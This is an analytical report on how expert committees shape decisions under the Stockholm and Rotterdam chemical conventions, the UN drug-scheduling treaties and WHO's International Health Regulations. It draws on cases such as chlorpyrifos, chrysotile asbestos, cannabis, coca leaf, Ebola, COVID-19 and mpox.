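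Russia and Costa Rica requested two of the 15 additions, and Cameroon and Sierra Leone had announced two more at the committee. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) attributes the rest to "many parties", which cited food security and a lack of alternatives proven to work in their own conditions.

That defence is stronger for some crops than for others. The list includes termites on teff, a cereal grown mainly in Ethiopia, where quite possibly nobody has tested the substitutes. The committee's demand for evidence puts such countries at a disadvantage, because their farmers may have a real need and no study to prove it. But the committee had examined the cases for cotton and maize and rejected them on the merits. Russia, which has the research capacity, could have made its case for rapeseed long before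 the last two days. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a campaign group, complained that governments had added many exemptions "just in case".

A government can use an exemption only if it registers for it, and under Article 4 registrations normally lapse five years after the listing takes effect. The UN sent out notice of the listing on 16 December 2025, more than seven months after the conference's decision. The listing takes effect one year after that notice, on 16 December 2026, so the exemptions should end in December 2031. The conference can extend exemptions, and in 2025 it gave South Korea until June 2030 to keep using firefighting foam containing PFOA, a fluorinated chemical listed in 2019.

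### UV-328: a listing reopened

The conference listed UV-328 in 2023. During the committee's review, the airline industry had assured members that it was already replacing the chemical in its sealing tapes and adhesives. The assurance was wrong, and after the listing UV-328 turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft on order for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained 8 or 9 grams, so together they held at most about 36 kilograms.

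Governments waiting for these aircraft would breach the treaty when they took delivery. Several had already opted out of the listing, which also freed them from the ban on all other uses of UV-328. In 2025 Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for the aircraft parts, and for the first time the conference had to consider amending a listing it had already adopted.

Delegates worried that companies would learn to stay silent during a review and come to the conference years later with a request. Few were concerned about the quantity involved, 36 kilograms. The conference granted the exemption for use only, limited it to named aircraft parts and set it to expire at the end of 2030. It asked governments that use the exemption to report the quantities each year, as far as they can, and asked the committee to assess the reports. In a linked decision, the conference "strongly urges" parties not to add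 exemptions in this way again, but any party can still propose another amendment.

The committee had no part in this decision. When its Kenyan member asked in September 2025 whether it would discuss the new exemption, Dawson answered that the conference had given it no mandate. On substance, the conference probably chose well, because an opt-out releases a government from the whole ban, whereas the exemption covered a few grams per aircraft. The main failure came earlier, when the committee relied on an industry association that did not know what was in its members' products.

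### A record of 25 out of 25

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gave a count of 22 out of 22 in October 2025, but it had reported the same count in September 2024, so the later figure evidently left out the three chemicals that the conference listed in May 2025. Including them brings the count to 25 out of 25.

The committee's 2026 meeting was due to take place in Rome from 21 to 25 September, according to a preview of the meeting. It could not list any chemicals, because only the conference can do that, and the conference next meets in Panama City in April 2027. The brominated dioxins, the only new chemicals before the committee in 2025, had not cleared the second stage and still had to go through the risk management evaluation.

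A record like this could mean that governments defer to the experts, or that the difficult bargaining happens in any of several places the count does not cover.

Exemptions are the most visible way to weaken a listing. Chlorpyrifos, listed with 22 exemptions, counts as one listing, the same as PFHxS, which the conference banned in 2022 with none. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the Stockholm delegates as proud that they have never overturned a recommendation from the committee. That pride gives a reluctant government a reason to accept a listing and negotiate over the exemptions. Conditions for negotiating them well were poor in 2025. Talks on medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of chemicals used mainly to soften PVC, ran into the second week, after many delegations' experts had gone home. One delegate told the Bulletin that the flood of exemption requests made the committee's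 work "seem irrelevant". The EU asked parties to stop the practice, though an observer recalled that the EU had itself sought defence exemptions for the paraffins.

The conference's changes to the committee's text can also strengthen a listing. The committee had recommended defining the same paraffins by a chlorine content of 45% or more, with a list of molecular formulas as an explanatory note. The conference made the formulas part of the definition, which brought more substances under the ban, although concentrations of up to 3% may still count as trace contamination.

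The record also doesn't show delay, because it includes a chemical only after the committee has finished reviewing it. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a related group, were therefore missing from the record during their ten years under review. The committee then recommended them, and the conference listed them in 2017. The record also leaves out opt-outs and states that have to ratify each listing but have not yet done so.

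Political influence on the agenda is the hardest kind to measure. Governments probably propose chemicals that they expect to be accepted. The twelve substances that the Stockholm Convention covered from the start were mostly out of use already, and 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos by the time the committee recommended a ban. Governments also nominate the committee's members, who can anticipate what their capitals will accept. Nobody has shown how many chemicals stay off the agenda for these reasons. But a process that filters out likely failures early would probably produce a perfect record whether or not the conference deferred to the committee.

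Norway has nominated the flame retardant DBDPE for listing, and the EU has nominated another, TBPH. DBDPE production has grown over the past decade largely because manufacturers needed to replace decaBDE, which the conference listed in 2017. The National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* advises companies to find out which of their products contain the two substances and whether they have data to support a future exemption request. Companies that follow this advice will be preparing to seek exemptions that would weaken a ban, but they will also be giving the committee, in time, the kind of information it lacked on UV-328.

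### The Rotterdam Convention: the same step by consensus

The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters to pass on information about the chemicals in its Annex III and lets each importing government decide whether to accept them, a procedure known as prior informed consent. The treaty itself does not ban any chemicals. Its Chemical Review Committee has a narrower job than the Stockholm committee. When governments in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical and notified the secretariat, the committee checks whether their notifications meet the treaty's criteria. If they do, it drafts a guidance document and recommends the chemical for Annex III.

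The two treaties differ in how their conferences decide on listings. Article 22 of the Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to add a chemical to Annex III and does not allow a vote if consensus fails. A listing also applies to every party, because the treaty has no opt-out for Annex III. The two treaties had very different results at their last three conferences.

| Conference | Stockholm: recommended chemicals listed | Rotterdam: recommended chemicals listed |
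|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2023 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

The Rotterdam totals include chemicals carried over from earlier conferences. If each chemical is counted once, the conference listed five of 13 over the three meetings, and the other eight are still pending.

Chlorpyrifos is close to a controlled comparison of the two conventions, since both conferences considered it in Geneva in the same week. The Stockholm parties agreed on 4 May 2025 to eliminate it, but on 8 May the Rotterdam parties failed to agree that exporters should tell importers about it. Russia opposed the Rotterdam listing and disputed that chlorpyrifos met the listing criteria.

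Voting alone does not explain this, because the Stockholm parties did not vote on chlorpyrifos either. The possibility of a vote must have some effect, since an isolated government knows it can lose. But the Stockholm Convention also lets such a government ask for an exemption. Russia wanted to use chlorpyrifos on rapeseed, got its exemption and let the ban through. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a government cannot request an exemption or opt out, so it can only accept or block a listing it dislikes.

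An Annex III listing only requires information, but governments that block listings argue that they have effects beyond the treaty's text. The Food and Agriculture Organization treats the pesticides in the annex as highly hazardous, and a separate global framework aims to end the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina claims that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of markets. Observers replied that certifiers had put many of these pesticides on their own lists before the treaty listed them. Some delegates also argued that mercury, methyl bromide and chlorpyrifos did not need a Rotterdam listing because other treaties already control them.

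Brazil criticises the committee for relying on national decisions that it says "clearly lack in quality". That may be fair for some chemicals, since the committee responds to bans by two governments. But the criticism doesn't explain opposition to listing chemicals that the conference itself has agreed meet the criteria, such as the herbicide acetochlor. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a simpler explanation, that almost all the opposition to the eight remaining chemicals comes from countries that produce them. Countries that used fenthion and carbosulfan had held up those two pesticides, which were listed in 2025.

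### Chrysotile asbestos since 2006

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the form of asbestos that the construction industry still uses in large amounts. It causes cancer, as do the other five forms, which are already in Annex III. The committee recommended adding chrysotile, and in 2006 the conference agreed that it met all the criteria. But several governments refused to list it, and the conference has kept returning to the question since.

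The governments opposing the listing of chrysotile asbestos have changed over the years. Canada, then a major exporter, objected in 2011 and later banned asbestos at home. In 2025 many of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties supported the listing and six opposed it. One objection is enough to block a listing under that convention, so the conference moved chrysotile to its 2027 agenda. Under the Stockholm Convention, where three quarters of those voting can approve a listing, six votes could have defeated it only if fewer than 24 governments had voted.

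Supporters have tried several ways around the consensus rule. The conference set up a working group in 2015, but it reported in 2019 without a solution. In 2017 a group of African governments proposed an amendment that would have let a three-quarters majority add chemicals to Annex III when consensus failed, but the conference did not adopt it.

A more ingenious attempt relied on the treaty's voting rules. Additions to Annex III need consensus, but the parties can create a new annex by a three-quarters vote, as they did in 2019 to set up a compliance mechanism that a minority had blocked for years. In 2023 supporters proposed another annex, for chemicals that met the criteria but could not get consensus. Countries that ratified it would have applied prior informed consent to those chemicals among themselves. This would have let the majority go ahead without binding the objectors, roughly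 as the Stockholm Convention does. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority.

In 2025 the conference moved, if anything, in the opposite direction. It again left its general rule on voting in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and postponed the matter to 2027. Kazakhstan, which produces chrysotile, proposed removing from the agenda any item still unresolved after three ordinary meetings. This would have let a government block an item permanently by holding out for three conferences. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

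Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the Rotterdam Convention's effectiveness, but the EU refused to create another body. The parties could agree only on online training for members of the Chemical Review Committee and a translation of its handbook. These measures went to the committee even though several delegates had pointed out that it was doing its job and that the blockage was in the conference.

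Meanwhile, in September 2026, the committee adopted a guidance document on methyl parathion, an insecticide that Brazil and the EU have banned, and sent it to the 2027 conference, according to Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026). At least nine chemicals are now waiting for the conference to decide on them. The agenda for the same committee meeting listed up to 22 notifications on eight more chemicals, among them the herbicide atrazine, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026).

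## Drug scheduling: the WHO expert committee and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs

Fifty-three governments decide which drugs to control on behalf of more than 180, whereas every party to the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions takes part in the decision to list a chemical. The 53 sit on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations body in Vienna, and usually vote once a year. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses each substance before the vote. The later of the two main drug treaties makes that assessment binding on medical and scientific questions and leaves everything else to governments.

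### Two treaties, eight schedules

The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (United Nations, 1961) covers mainly opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) covers mainly hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives. Each has four schedules, but the same schedule number means different things in the two treaties.

Under the 1961 treaty, Schedule I holds most of the controlled drugs, including heroin and cocaine, and parties must limit their use to medicine and science. Schedule II has somewhat lighter rules for drugs such as codeine, and Schedule III relaxes the rules for certain medicines. Schedule IV is the strictest and repeats the Schedule I drugs considered especially dangerous and of little medical value, which governments may need to ban outright. Under the 1971 treaty, the rules become less strict from Schedule I, which includes LSD, to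 Schedule IV, which includes diazepam (Valium).

A party or WHO starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General that a substance should be added to, removed from or moved between the schedules. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then reviews the substance. The committee has met since 1949 and has reviewed about 450 substances, according to a WHO official quoted in CND Blog's *The forty-eighth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025). A preliminary review establishes whether a substance needs closer study. A critical review gathers the evidence on its effects, abuse and medical uses, and is the usual basis for a recommendation. WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents* lists five critical reviews and two preliminary ones on the agenda for October 2026.

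The committee hears outsiders in a public session and then deliberates in private. It decides by consensus and normally postpones a recommendation if members disagree. WHO sends its recommendations to the Secretary-General, and the Commission votes on any change.

### How much the advice weighs

Under the 1961 treaty, WHO must find that a substance is open to abuse and causes harm in ways similar to a drug already listed, or that it can be converted into one. The Commission may then act "in accordance with" WHO's recommendation. On the usual reading, it can accept or reject the recommendation but cannot choose a different schedule.

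Under the longer 1971 test, WHO must find that the substance can cause dependence and alter the mind, or that it resembles a listed substance in its abuse and harm. It must also find enough evidence of actual or likely abuse to justify international control. Its assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. If WHO finds that a sedative causes dependence, for example, the Commission cannot reject that finding, but it can decide that control would cost too much or choose a schedule that WHO did not recommend.

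| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed | more than half of the members voting | two thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Controls before a decision | the Commission can order parties to apply Schedule I rules provisionally | parties must only consider applying controls |
| Decision takes effect | when a party receives notice | 180 days after notice |
| Opt-out | none | partial, for "exceptional circumstances", with minimum controls |
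| Appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council | within 90 days | within 180 days |

The difference between the two treaties' majority rules matters most when members are absent. In March 2026 the Commission added two synthetic opioids under the 1961 treaty and a synthetic cannabinoid under the 1971 treaty. A machine transcript published by the United Nations (2026) records votes of 48–0 with one abstention, 49–0 and 49–0. With 49 members voting, 14 votes against would have defeated the cannabinoid proposal, while defeating either opioid proposal would have taken 25.

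### Cannabis: one recommendation out of eight

In January 2019 WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations from its first critical review of cannabis. The main one was to remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty and keep them in Schedule I. The Commission postponed its decision in March 2019, partly because the United States and other governments objected, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves WHO recommendation*. It postponed again in March 2020. In the meantime, over 600 experts from more than 100 countries attended its online meetings, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020).

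The vote came on 2 December 2020. These are the results that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) published:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Add dronabinol (THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis) to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| Delete cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
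| Add a footnote exempting preparations that are mainly cannabidiol, with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 |
| Move certain THC medicines to Schedule III | rejected by consensus | | |

The other three recommendations were follow-up steps to the dronabinol proposal, which was meant to bring THC and cannabis under the same treaty. They lapsed when that proposal failed.

If one supporter of the first proposal had switched sides, the vote would have been tied 26–26 and the proposal would have failed. Under the 1971 majority rule, the actual vote would have fallen nine short. Russia had organised a group of countries, 15 of them with votes, against any change to cannabis scheduling. According to TNI's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy*, they argued that changes would cause confusion. This argument concerns consequences and does not address the medical evidence.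 The one proposal that passed had limited practical effect because cannabis remains in Schedule I.

"Politics overrode science" is too simple an explanation for all four rejections. Germany, the Netherlands and Colombia voted to take cannabis out of Schedule IV but voted against the cannabidiol footnote, so hostility to reform can't explain their votes. On dronabinol, Canada, Mexico and the United States switched from yes to no, while Afghanistan, Hungary and Peru switched from no to yes. Some of WHO's proposals were also open to criticism on their merits. Walsh's *The WHO's First-Ever "Critical Review" of Cannabis* supported some of the recommendations but called some of the methods "dubious". Neither treaty requires the Commission to give reasons for rejecting advice, so outsiders have to guess from the roll calls which objections mattered.

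### Ketamine: a government against the experts

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people take recreationally. In 2014 China proposed adding it to Schedule I of the 1971 treaty. The expert committee had already declined to recommend control, and it declined again that year. Doctors can use ketamine without the equipment that other anaesthetics need, and in many rural hospitals in poor countries it is the only one available. The committee feared that controls would cut off supplies, and judged that misuse was not a global threat to public health.

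China then asked for Schedule IV, the least restrictive, instead. In March 2015 the Commission postponed its decision by consensus and asked WHO for more information. The committee reviewed ketamine again that year and came to the same conclusion, and ketamine has stayed off the schedules.

The postponement left open whether governments may schedule a substance when WHO advises against it. On one reading of Article 2, the Commission can schedule a substance only if WHO finds that it warrants control. On another, a government's notification is enough to bring the substance before the Commission, which must accept WHO's medical facts but can judge the social harm to be more serious than WHO did. The first reading fits the text better, because the article leaves WHO to decide whether abuse is serious enough to warrant control. China would in any case have needed 36 votes, which may explain the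 postponement just as well as respect for the experts does.

Governments that want ketamine controlled now lobby WHO. At the Commission's March 2026 session, Kenya said that ketamine misuse was rising and asked WHO to keep the drug under discussion. Kenya also asked for a review of tramadol, an opioid painkiller. Nigeria told the Commission that traffickers were flooding West Africa with high-dose tramadol because no treaty controlled it.

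### Coca leaf: the experts keep the ban

Coca leaf typically contains 0.2–0.8% cocaine, and people in the Andes have chewed it or drunk it as tea for thousands of years. The leaf has been in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty from the start. Jelsma (2026), in *The World Health Organization coca review*, traces the listing to WHO advice from the 1950s that he considers biased and racist. He also reports that a 1995 WHO study found no harm from traditional use, but that WHO never published it because the United States threatened to cut the organization's funding.

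The 1961 treaty has no opt-out for Schedule I, so to protect coca chewing at home, Bolivia left the treaty and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation, over objections from the United States and several European countries. In June 2023 Bolivia asked for a critical review of the coca leaf, and Colombia later supported the request.

Four academic teams spent more than a year reviewing the literature on coca leaf and found no evidence of meaningful harm to public health and no significant potential for dependence. The expert committee, a separate group of 14, considered their findings in October 2025. It accepted that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea did not seem to pose a serious risk, but advised keeping it in Schedule I because producers can easily turn it into cocaine. WHO announced the recommendation on 2 December 2025.

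The recommendation rested on the word "convertible". Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca review denouement*, argue that the term refers to chemical precursors, whose molecules a manufacturer alters to make a drug. Cocaine is already present in the leaf, and producers extract it with solvents. They add that the committee had not used convertibility as an argument in its reviews of cannabis, khat or kratom. In 1992, however, the committee had said that coca was properly scheduled because cocaine was easy to extract.

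WHO's Deus Mubangizi defended the broader meaning of "conversion" in December 2025, according to CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations*. He said the treaty does not define the term chemically, and that its "spirit" is to control anything that people can easily change into something dangerous.

The committee's other reason was that cocaine production was rising and weaker controls on the leaf could increase it further. World production passed 3,700 tonnes in 2023, up 34% in a year, according to Infobae's *Gustavo Petro llegó a Europa después de votar* (2026). Critics answer that the increase happened while the leaf was in Schedule I, and that separate articles of the 1961 treaty would still control coca growing if the leaf were removed from the schedule. Mubangizi replied that poor enforcement was no reason to drop a control. Neither side can show what production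 would have been under different rules.

Jelsma and Walsh also calculate that extracting a kilogram of cocaine would take about 700,000 coca tea bags, costing almost $90,000 at Colombian prices, while a kilogram of cocaine sells for around $20,000 wholesale in Europe. This largely answers the fear that coca tea would be used to make cocaine. The calculation is less relevant to legal bulk shipments of leaf, where the risk would depend on how well governments enforced the remaining controls.

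Because WHO recommended no change, the Commission had nothing to vote on in March 2026 and took no decision on coca. WHO (2026) nevertheless wrote that the Commission "confirmed" the conclusion and that member states endorsed it. Ghana welcomed the outcome at the session, and the United States and the EU had supported it earlier, but speakers from civil society attacked the recommendation. The dispute continued in October 2026, when the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples opened a meeting in Geneva on what IDPC's *From flawed review to real change* (2026) calls a "flawed critical review".

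### Did the split protect the science?

The division of labour in the 1971 treaty should keep governments from voting on pharmacology, and in these cases they didn't. The "determinative" clause probably doesn't explain this, because governments also left WHO's medical findings on cannabis alone under the 1961 treaty, which has no such clause, even though they voted down most of the recommendations. The requirement that WHO assess a substance first probably matters more, because it gives governments a reason to take their medical arguments to the committee.

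This gives governments a reason to try to influence the committee itself. The United States, France and Peru had all spoken against removing coca leaf from the schedules before the recommendation appeared. Jelsma and Walsh conclude that these statements clearly influenced the recommendation, because the committee's reasoning resembles what those governments said. Outsiders cannot confirm this, since the committee met in private and recorded no dissent. The committee also reached a similar conclusion in 1992, which is some evidence against the influence.

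The choice of experts is better documented. WHO's secretariat excluded anyone from the Andean region or with earlier expertise on coca, saying they might have preconceived opinions. Yet it let staff from the International Narcotics Control Board and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which help run the existing controls, attend as observers and give legal advice. It is reasonable to exclude people with a stake in the outcome, but WHO did so for only one side.

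That legal advice mattered because the remaining dispute, over whether extraction counts as conversion, was about treaty interpretation. The academic teams had already answered the medical question, largely in coca's favour. The committee consisted of specialists in pharmacology, toxicology, psychiatry and drug dependence. When an American delegate asked WHO whether the committee had had proper legal advice, WHO answered that its own lawyers and the two observer bodies had provided it. The drafters of the 1971 convention tried to stop governments from overruling scientists on science, but they did much less to stop scientists from settling legal and political questions under a scientific label.

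Governments also cannot appeal a recommendation to leave a drug's schedule unchanged. The Economic and Social Council can review the Commission's decisions to change the schedules, but the Commission made no such decision on coca. Bolivia could ask for another review of coca, which would go to the same committee.

In March 2025 the Commission voted 30–3, with 18 abstentions, to set up a panel of 19 independent experts on how to carry out the drug treaties better. Argentina, Russia and the United States voted against. The Commission is due to debate the panel's conclusions in 2027, ahead of a broader review in 2029. By March 2026 donors had pledged about $486,000 of the estimated $900,000 cost, enough for two in-person meetings and a final report in English only.

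## The World Health Organization's emergency committees

The emergency committees that WHO convenes during disease outbreaks advise one official, its Director-General, who can act the same day without a vote. WHO's drug committee, by contrast, advises a commission of governments. The emergency committees give their view on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", a status that activates powers already in the International Health Regulations without changing the treaty's text.

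The Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, bind 197 parties. Committees considered eleven outbreaks between 2009 and 2024, and the WHO declared eight of them emergencies. The first committee, on the 2009 influenza pandemic, drew criticism because some of its members had ties to drug companies.

### How the Director-General decides

Article 1 of the Regulations defines an emergency as an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and "potentially" requires a coordinated international response. Unlike the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria, the definition sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of cases, deaths or affected countries.

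A government that detects a possible emergency must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. If the Director-General believes there is an emergency, he consults the government of the affected country. Under Article 12, if they agree that there is one, he then asks the committee what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must ask the committee whether there is an emergency before deciding. Until 2026, Directors-General always convened a committee before declaring an emergency.

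Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected government
- a decision chart in an annex to the Regulations
- the committee's advice
- scientific principles and evidence
- the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

The committee's advice has no special rank in this list. Article 49 leaves the final determination to the Director-General.

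The Director-General also has a good deal of control over the advice. Under Article 48 he selects the members from a roster of experts, and every state can have one nominee added to that roster. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The Director-General convenes the meeting, sets its agenda and supplies the information, but the members elect their own chair. Affected governments can present their case but cannot ask for a postponement.

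The WHO Director-General often chooses the same people for successive committees. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* lists 15 members for the committee that first met in 2022, and WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists 16 for its successor. Nine people are on both lists. Repeat members know the disease and the procedure, but if they misjudged the first outbreak, they may bring the same assumptions to the second.

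### Powers without binding force

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations, for example on isolating patients or screening travellers. They lapse after three months unless he renews them. The declaration also lets WHO share governments' reports with other states, which it generally may not do beforehand, except in some cases, such as when it has confirmed international spread.

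Temporary recommendations do not bind governments because the Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". A proposal to delete the word "non-binding" came up in the recent negotiations (Nannini and Burci, 2024, *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*), but the word is still in the text. Article 43 also lets governments adopt measures that depart from WHO's advice if they can justify them scientifically.

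The Regulations have no mechanism for checking whether governments follow the recommendations. Nannini and Burci nevertheless describe them as a benchmark for judging national measures, so a government that closes its border against WHO's advice can at least be asked to explain why. The weakness of the recommendations probably makes the rest of the arrangement possible, because governments would be much less likely to let one official declare an emergency without their vote if the declaration could close their ports.

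### Ebola, 2018–2019

In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in its eastern province of North Kivu. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, the last time after infected travellers had carried the virus into Uganda.

In June the committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but it advised against a declaration because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration had little to offer and could do a lot of harm, since other countries might restrict travel and trade. But the definition depends on whether an outbreak may need a coordinated response, and the committee was considering whether a declaration would help. An outbreak could easily meet the definition even if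 a declaration would not help.

The committee changed its advice on 17 July 2019, after a case in Goma, a city of well over a million people on the Rwandan border. The Director-General declared an emergency the same day. By then the outbreak had killed more than 1,600 people.

### COVID-19, January 2020

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020 and split almost evenly, according to its chair, Didier Houssin. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the members to meet again the next day, but they remained divided. Several thought a declaration was premature, partly because the procedure allowed only a yes-or-no decision. Tedros did not declare an international emergency, saying the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

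A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases, 18 other countries had reported cases, and the virus was passing between people outside China. On 30 January the committee almost unanimously advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request, concluded in 2021 that the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, about a week before WHO declared one. The panel also found that many governments did little after the declaration, and it called February a lost month. An earlier declaration would have helped only governments that were prepared to act on it.

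### Mpox, 2022 and 2024

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, had long circulated in parts of Africa before it began spreading in many other countries in 2022. On 23 June the committee advised against declaring an emergency, reportedly by 11 votes to three. On 21 July a majority still opposed it, by nine to six. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July anyway, the first time a Director-General had gone against a committee's majority.

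WHO had by then received reports of more than 16,000 cases from 75 countries and five deaths. The members who opposed a declaration pointed out that most patients recovered without serious illness and that nearly all cases were among men who have sex with men, who might face more stigma. Those in favour replied that the outbreak met the definition. The supporters had the better case on the wording, because the definition does not mention severity or stigma. The emergency ended in May 2023.

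The 2024 committee had an easier decision. A new strain was spreading from the DRC to its neighbours, and on 13 August the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared an emergency for the continent. WHO's committee met the next day and advised Tedros to declare an emergency, which he did that day. The committee met four more times, and on its advice he ended the emergency on 5 September 2025.

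Africa CDC's committee had reviewed the outbreak three days earlier and decided unanimously to keep the continental emergency in force, according to CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*. It judged the decline in cases too unstable to end the emergency. It also wanted to preserve political attention and funding, which partly explains why the two panels reached opposite conclusions about much the same outbreak.

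| Outbreak and meeting | Committee's advice | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, October 2018 to June 2019 | against, three times | no declaration |
| Ebola, 17 July 2019 | in favour | declared the same day |
| COVID-19, 22–23 January 2020 | split almost evenly | no declaration |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | in favour, almost unanimous | declared the same day |
| Mpox, 23 June 2022 | against, reportedly 11–3 | no declaration |
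| Mpox, 21 July 2022 | against, 9–6 | declared two days later |
| Mpox, 14 August 2024 | in favour | declared the same day |

### How consistently did committees apply the criteria?

Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020, *BMJ Global Health*) examined 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to COVID-19, to see which parts of the definition the committees relied on and how they justified their conclusions. They found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not say which ones an outbreak had met.

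Such a study can assess only what committees publish, and members may have reasoned more consistently than their short statements suggest. But governments also see only the statements, so unexplained decisions are a problem for them even if the discussion was sound.

The polio emergency is hard to reconcile with the word "extraordinary". It was declared in May 2014, and by December 2023 even the committee was worried about how long it had lasted, as Nannini and Burci note. The committee on MERS, a coronavirus that has killed hundreds of people, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration. There are reasonable arguments for both outcomes. Polio is close to eradication, so any spread across a border is a serious setback, while MERS mostly did not spread outside hospitals. But the definition doesn't specify how much weight a committee should give these considerations.

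Numerical thresholds would make the decisions more predictable, but they would work badly for new diseases, whose case counts reflect how much testing doctors have done. Requiring committees to address each part of the definition in writing would be more practical, and is close to what Mullen and colleagues recommend.

### The quarrel over a yes-or-no alarm

Critics argue that having only one level of alarm makes committees hesitate, because they must choose between the strongest signal and none. The January 2020 committee faced this difficulty. Several governments, including the United States, proposed an intermediate alert. One objection is that committees could use the lower level to avoid declaring the higher one. The January 2020 committee might have done so, and it is unclear whether governments that did little after the full alarm would have done more after a partial one.

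WHO can also make the choice less stark by issuing standing recommendations, which do not require an emergency and can cover a longer period. Tedros issued the first ones in August 2023, on COVID-19 and mpox, after both emergencies had ended. Before issuing them, he must consult a separate expert body, the Review Committee.

A second complaint is that the meetings are secret. WHO publishes the members' names and a report, but no transcript and no record of who took which side. Article 52 of the Regulations entitles members of the Review Committee to attach a dissenting opinion to its report, but Article 49 gives emergency committee members no such right and requires only a "brief summary report".

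Defenders say that confidentiality lets members speak freely. Some members work for governments, and the 2022 mpox committee included the chief epidemiologist of China's disease control agency. An expert in that position may find it easier to disagree with official policy in private. But outsiders cannot tell whether members who meet in private are giving independent advice or following their governments' instructions. Publishing the vote count without names, as WHO did in July 2022, seems a reasonable compromise because it shows how divided the experts were without revealing how each one voted.

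Fear of travel bans has had the most visible effect on the committees' advice. That fear has some basis. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, 58 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's recommendations, according to Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare. The United States announced entry restrictions on travellers from China the day after the COVID-19 declaration. It is unclear how many of these restrictions the declarations caused, because governments were also reacting to the outbreaks.

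Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott argued in 2019 that committees were weighing considerations outside the legal criteria. Article 1 defines what an emergency is and has no exception for emergencies that are awkward to declare. Article 12 gives the committees' practice some support, because it tells the Director-General to assess "the risk of interference with international traffic", but it concerns what he must consider, not what counts as an emergency. Withholding a declaration because some governments might ignore WHO's advice also unfairly deprives the governments that would follow it of a warning.

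### The 2024 amendments

Under Article 50 of the International Health Regulations, the Review Committee, rather than an Emergency Committee, makes technical recommendations on amendments. Governments prompted the recent changes. The United States submitted a package of amendments in January 2022, other states followed, and the total passed 300 proposals. The Review Committee assessed governments' proposals in 2022 and 2023, but its advice was not binding. The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024.

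The main change to the alarm is a new level called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an outbreak must already be an emergency of international concern and come from a communicable disease. It must also meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding those states' health-system capacity, or is at high risk of doing so
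- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society

The Director-General decides whether to declare the new level by the same procedure, with the committee's advice. The level responds to a problem from 2020, when many governments treated WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March as the real alarm, although the word had no legal meaning. Critics of the yes-or-no alarm had asked for a level below the existing one, but governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" of that kind. In the first weeks of an uncertain outbreak, a committee therefore still has to choose between advising the existing alarm and advising none.

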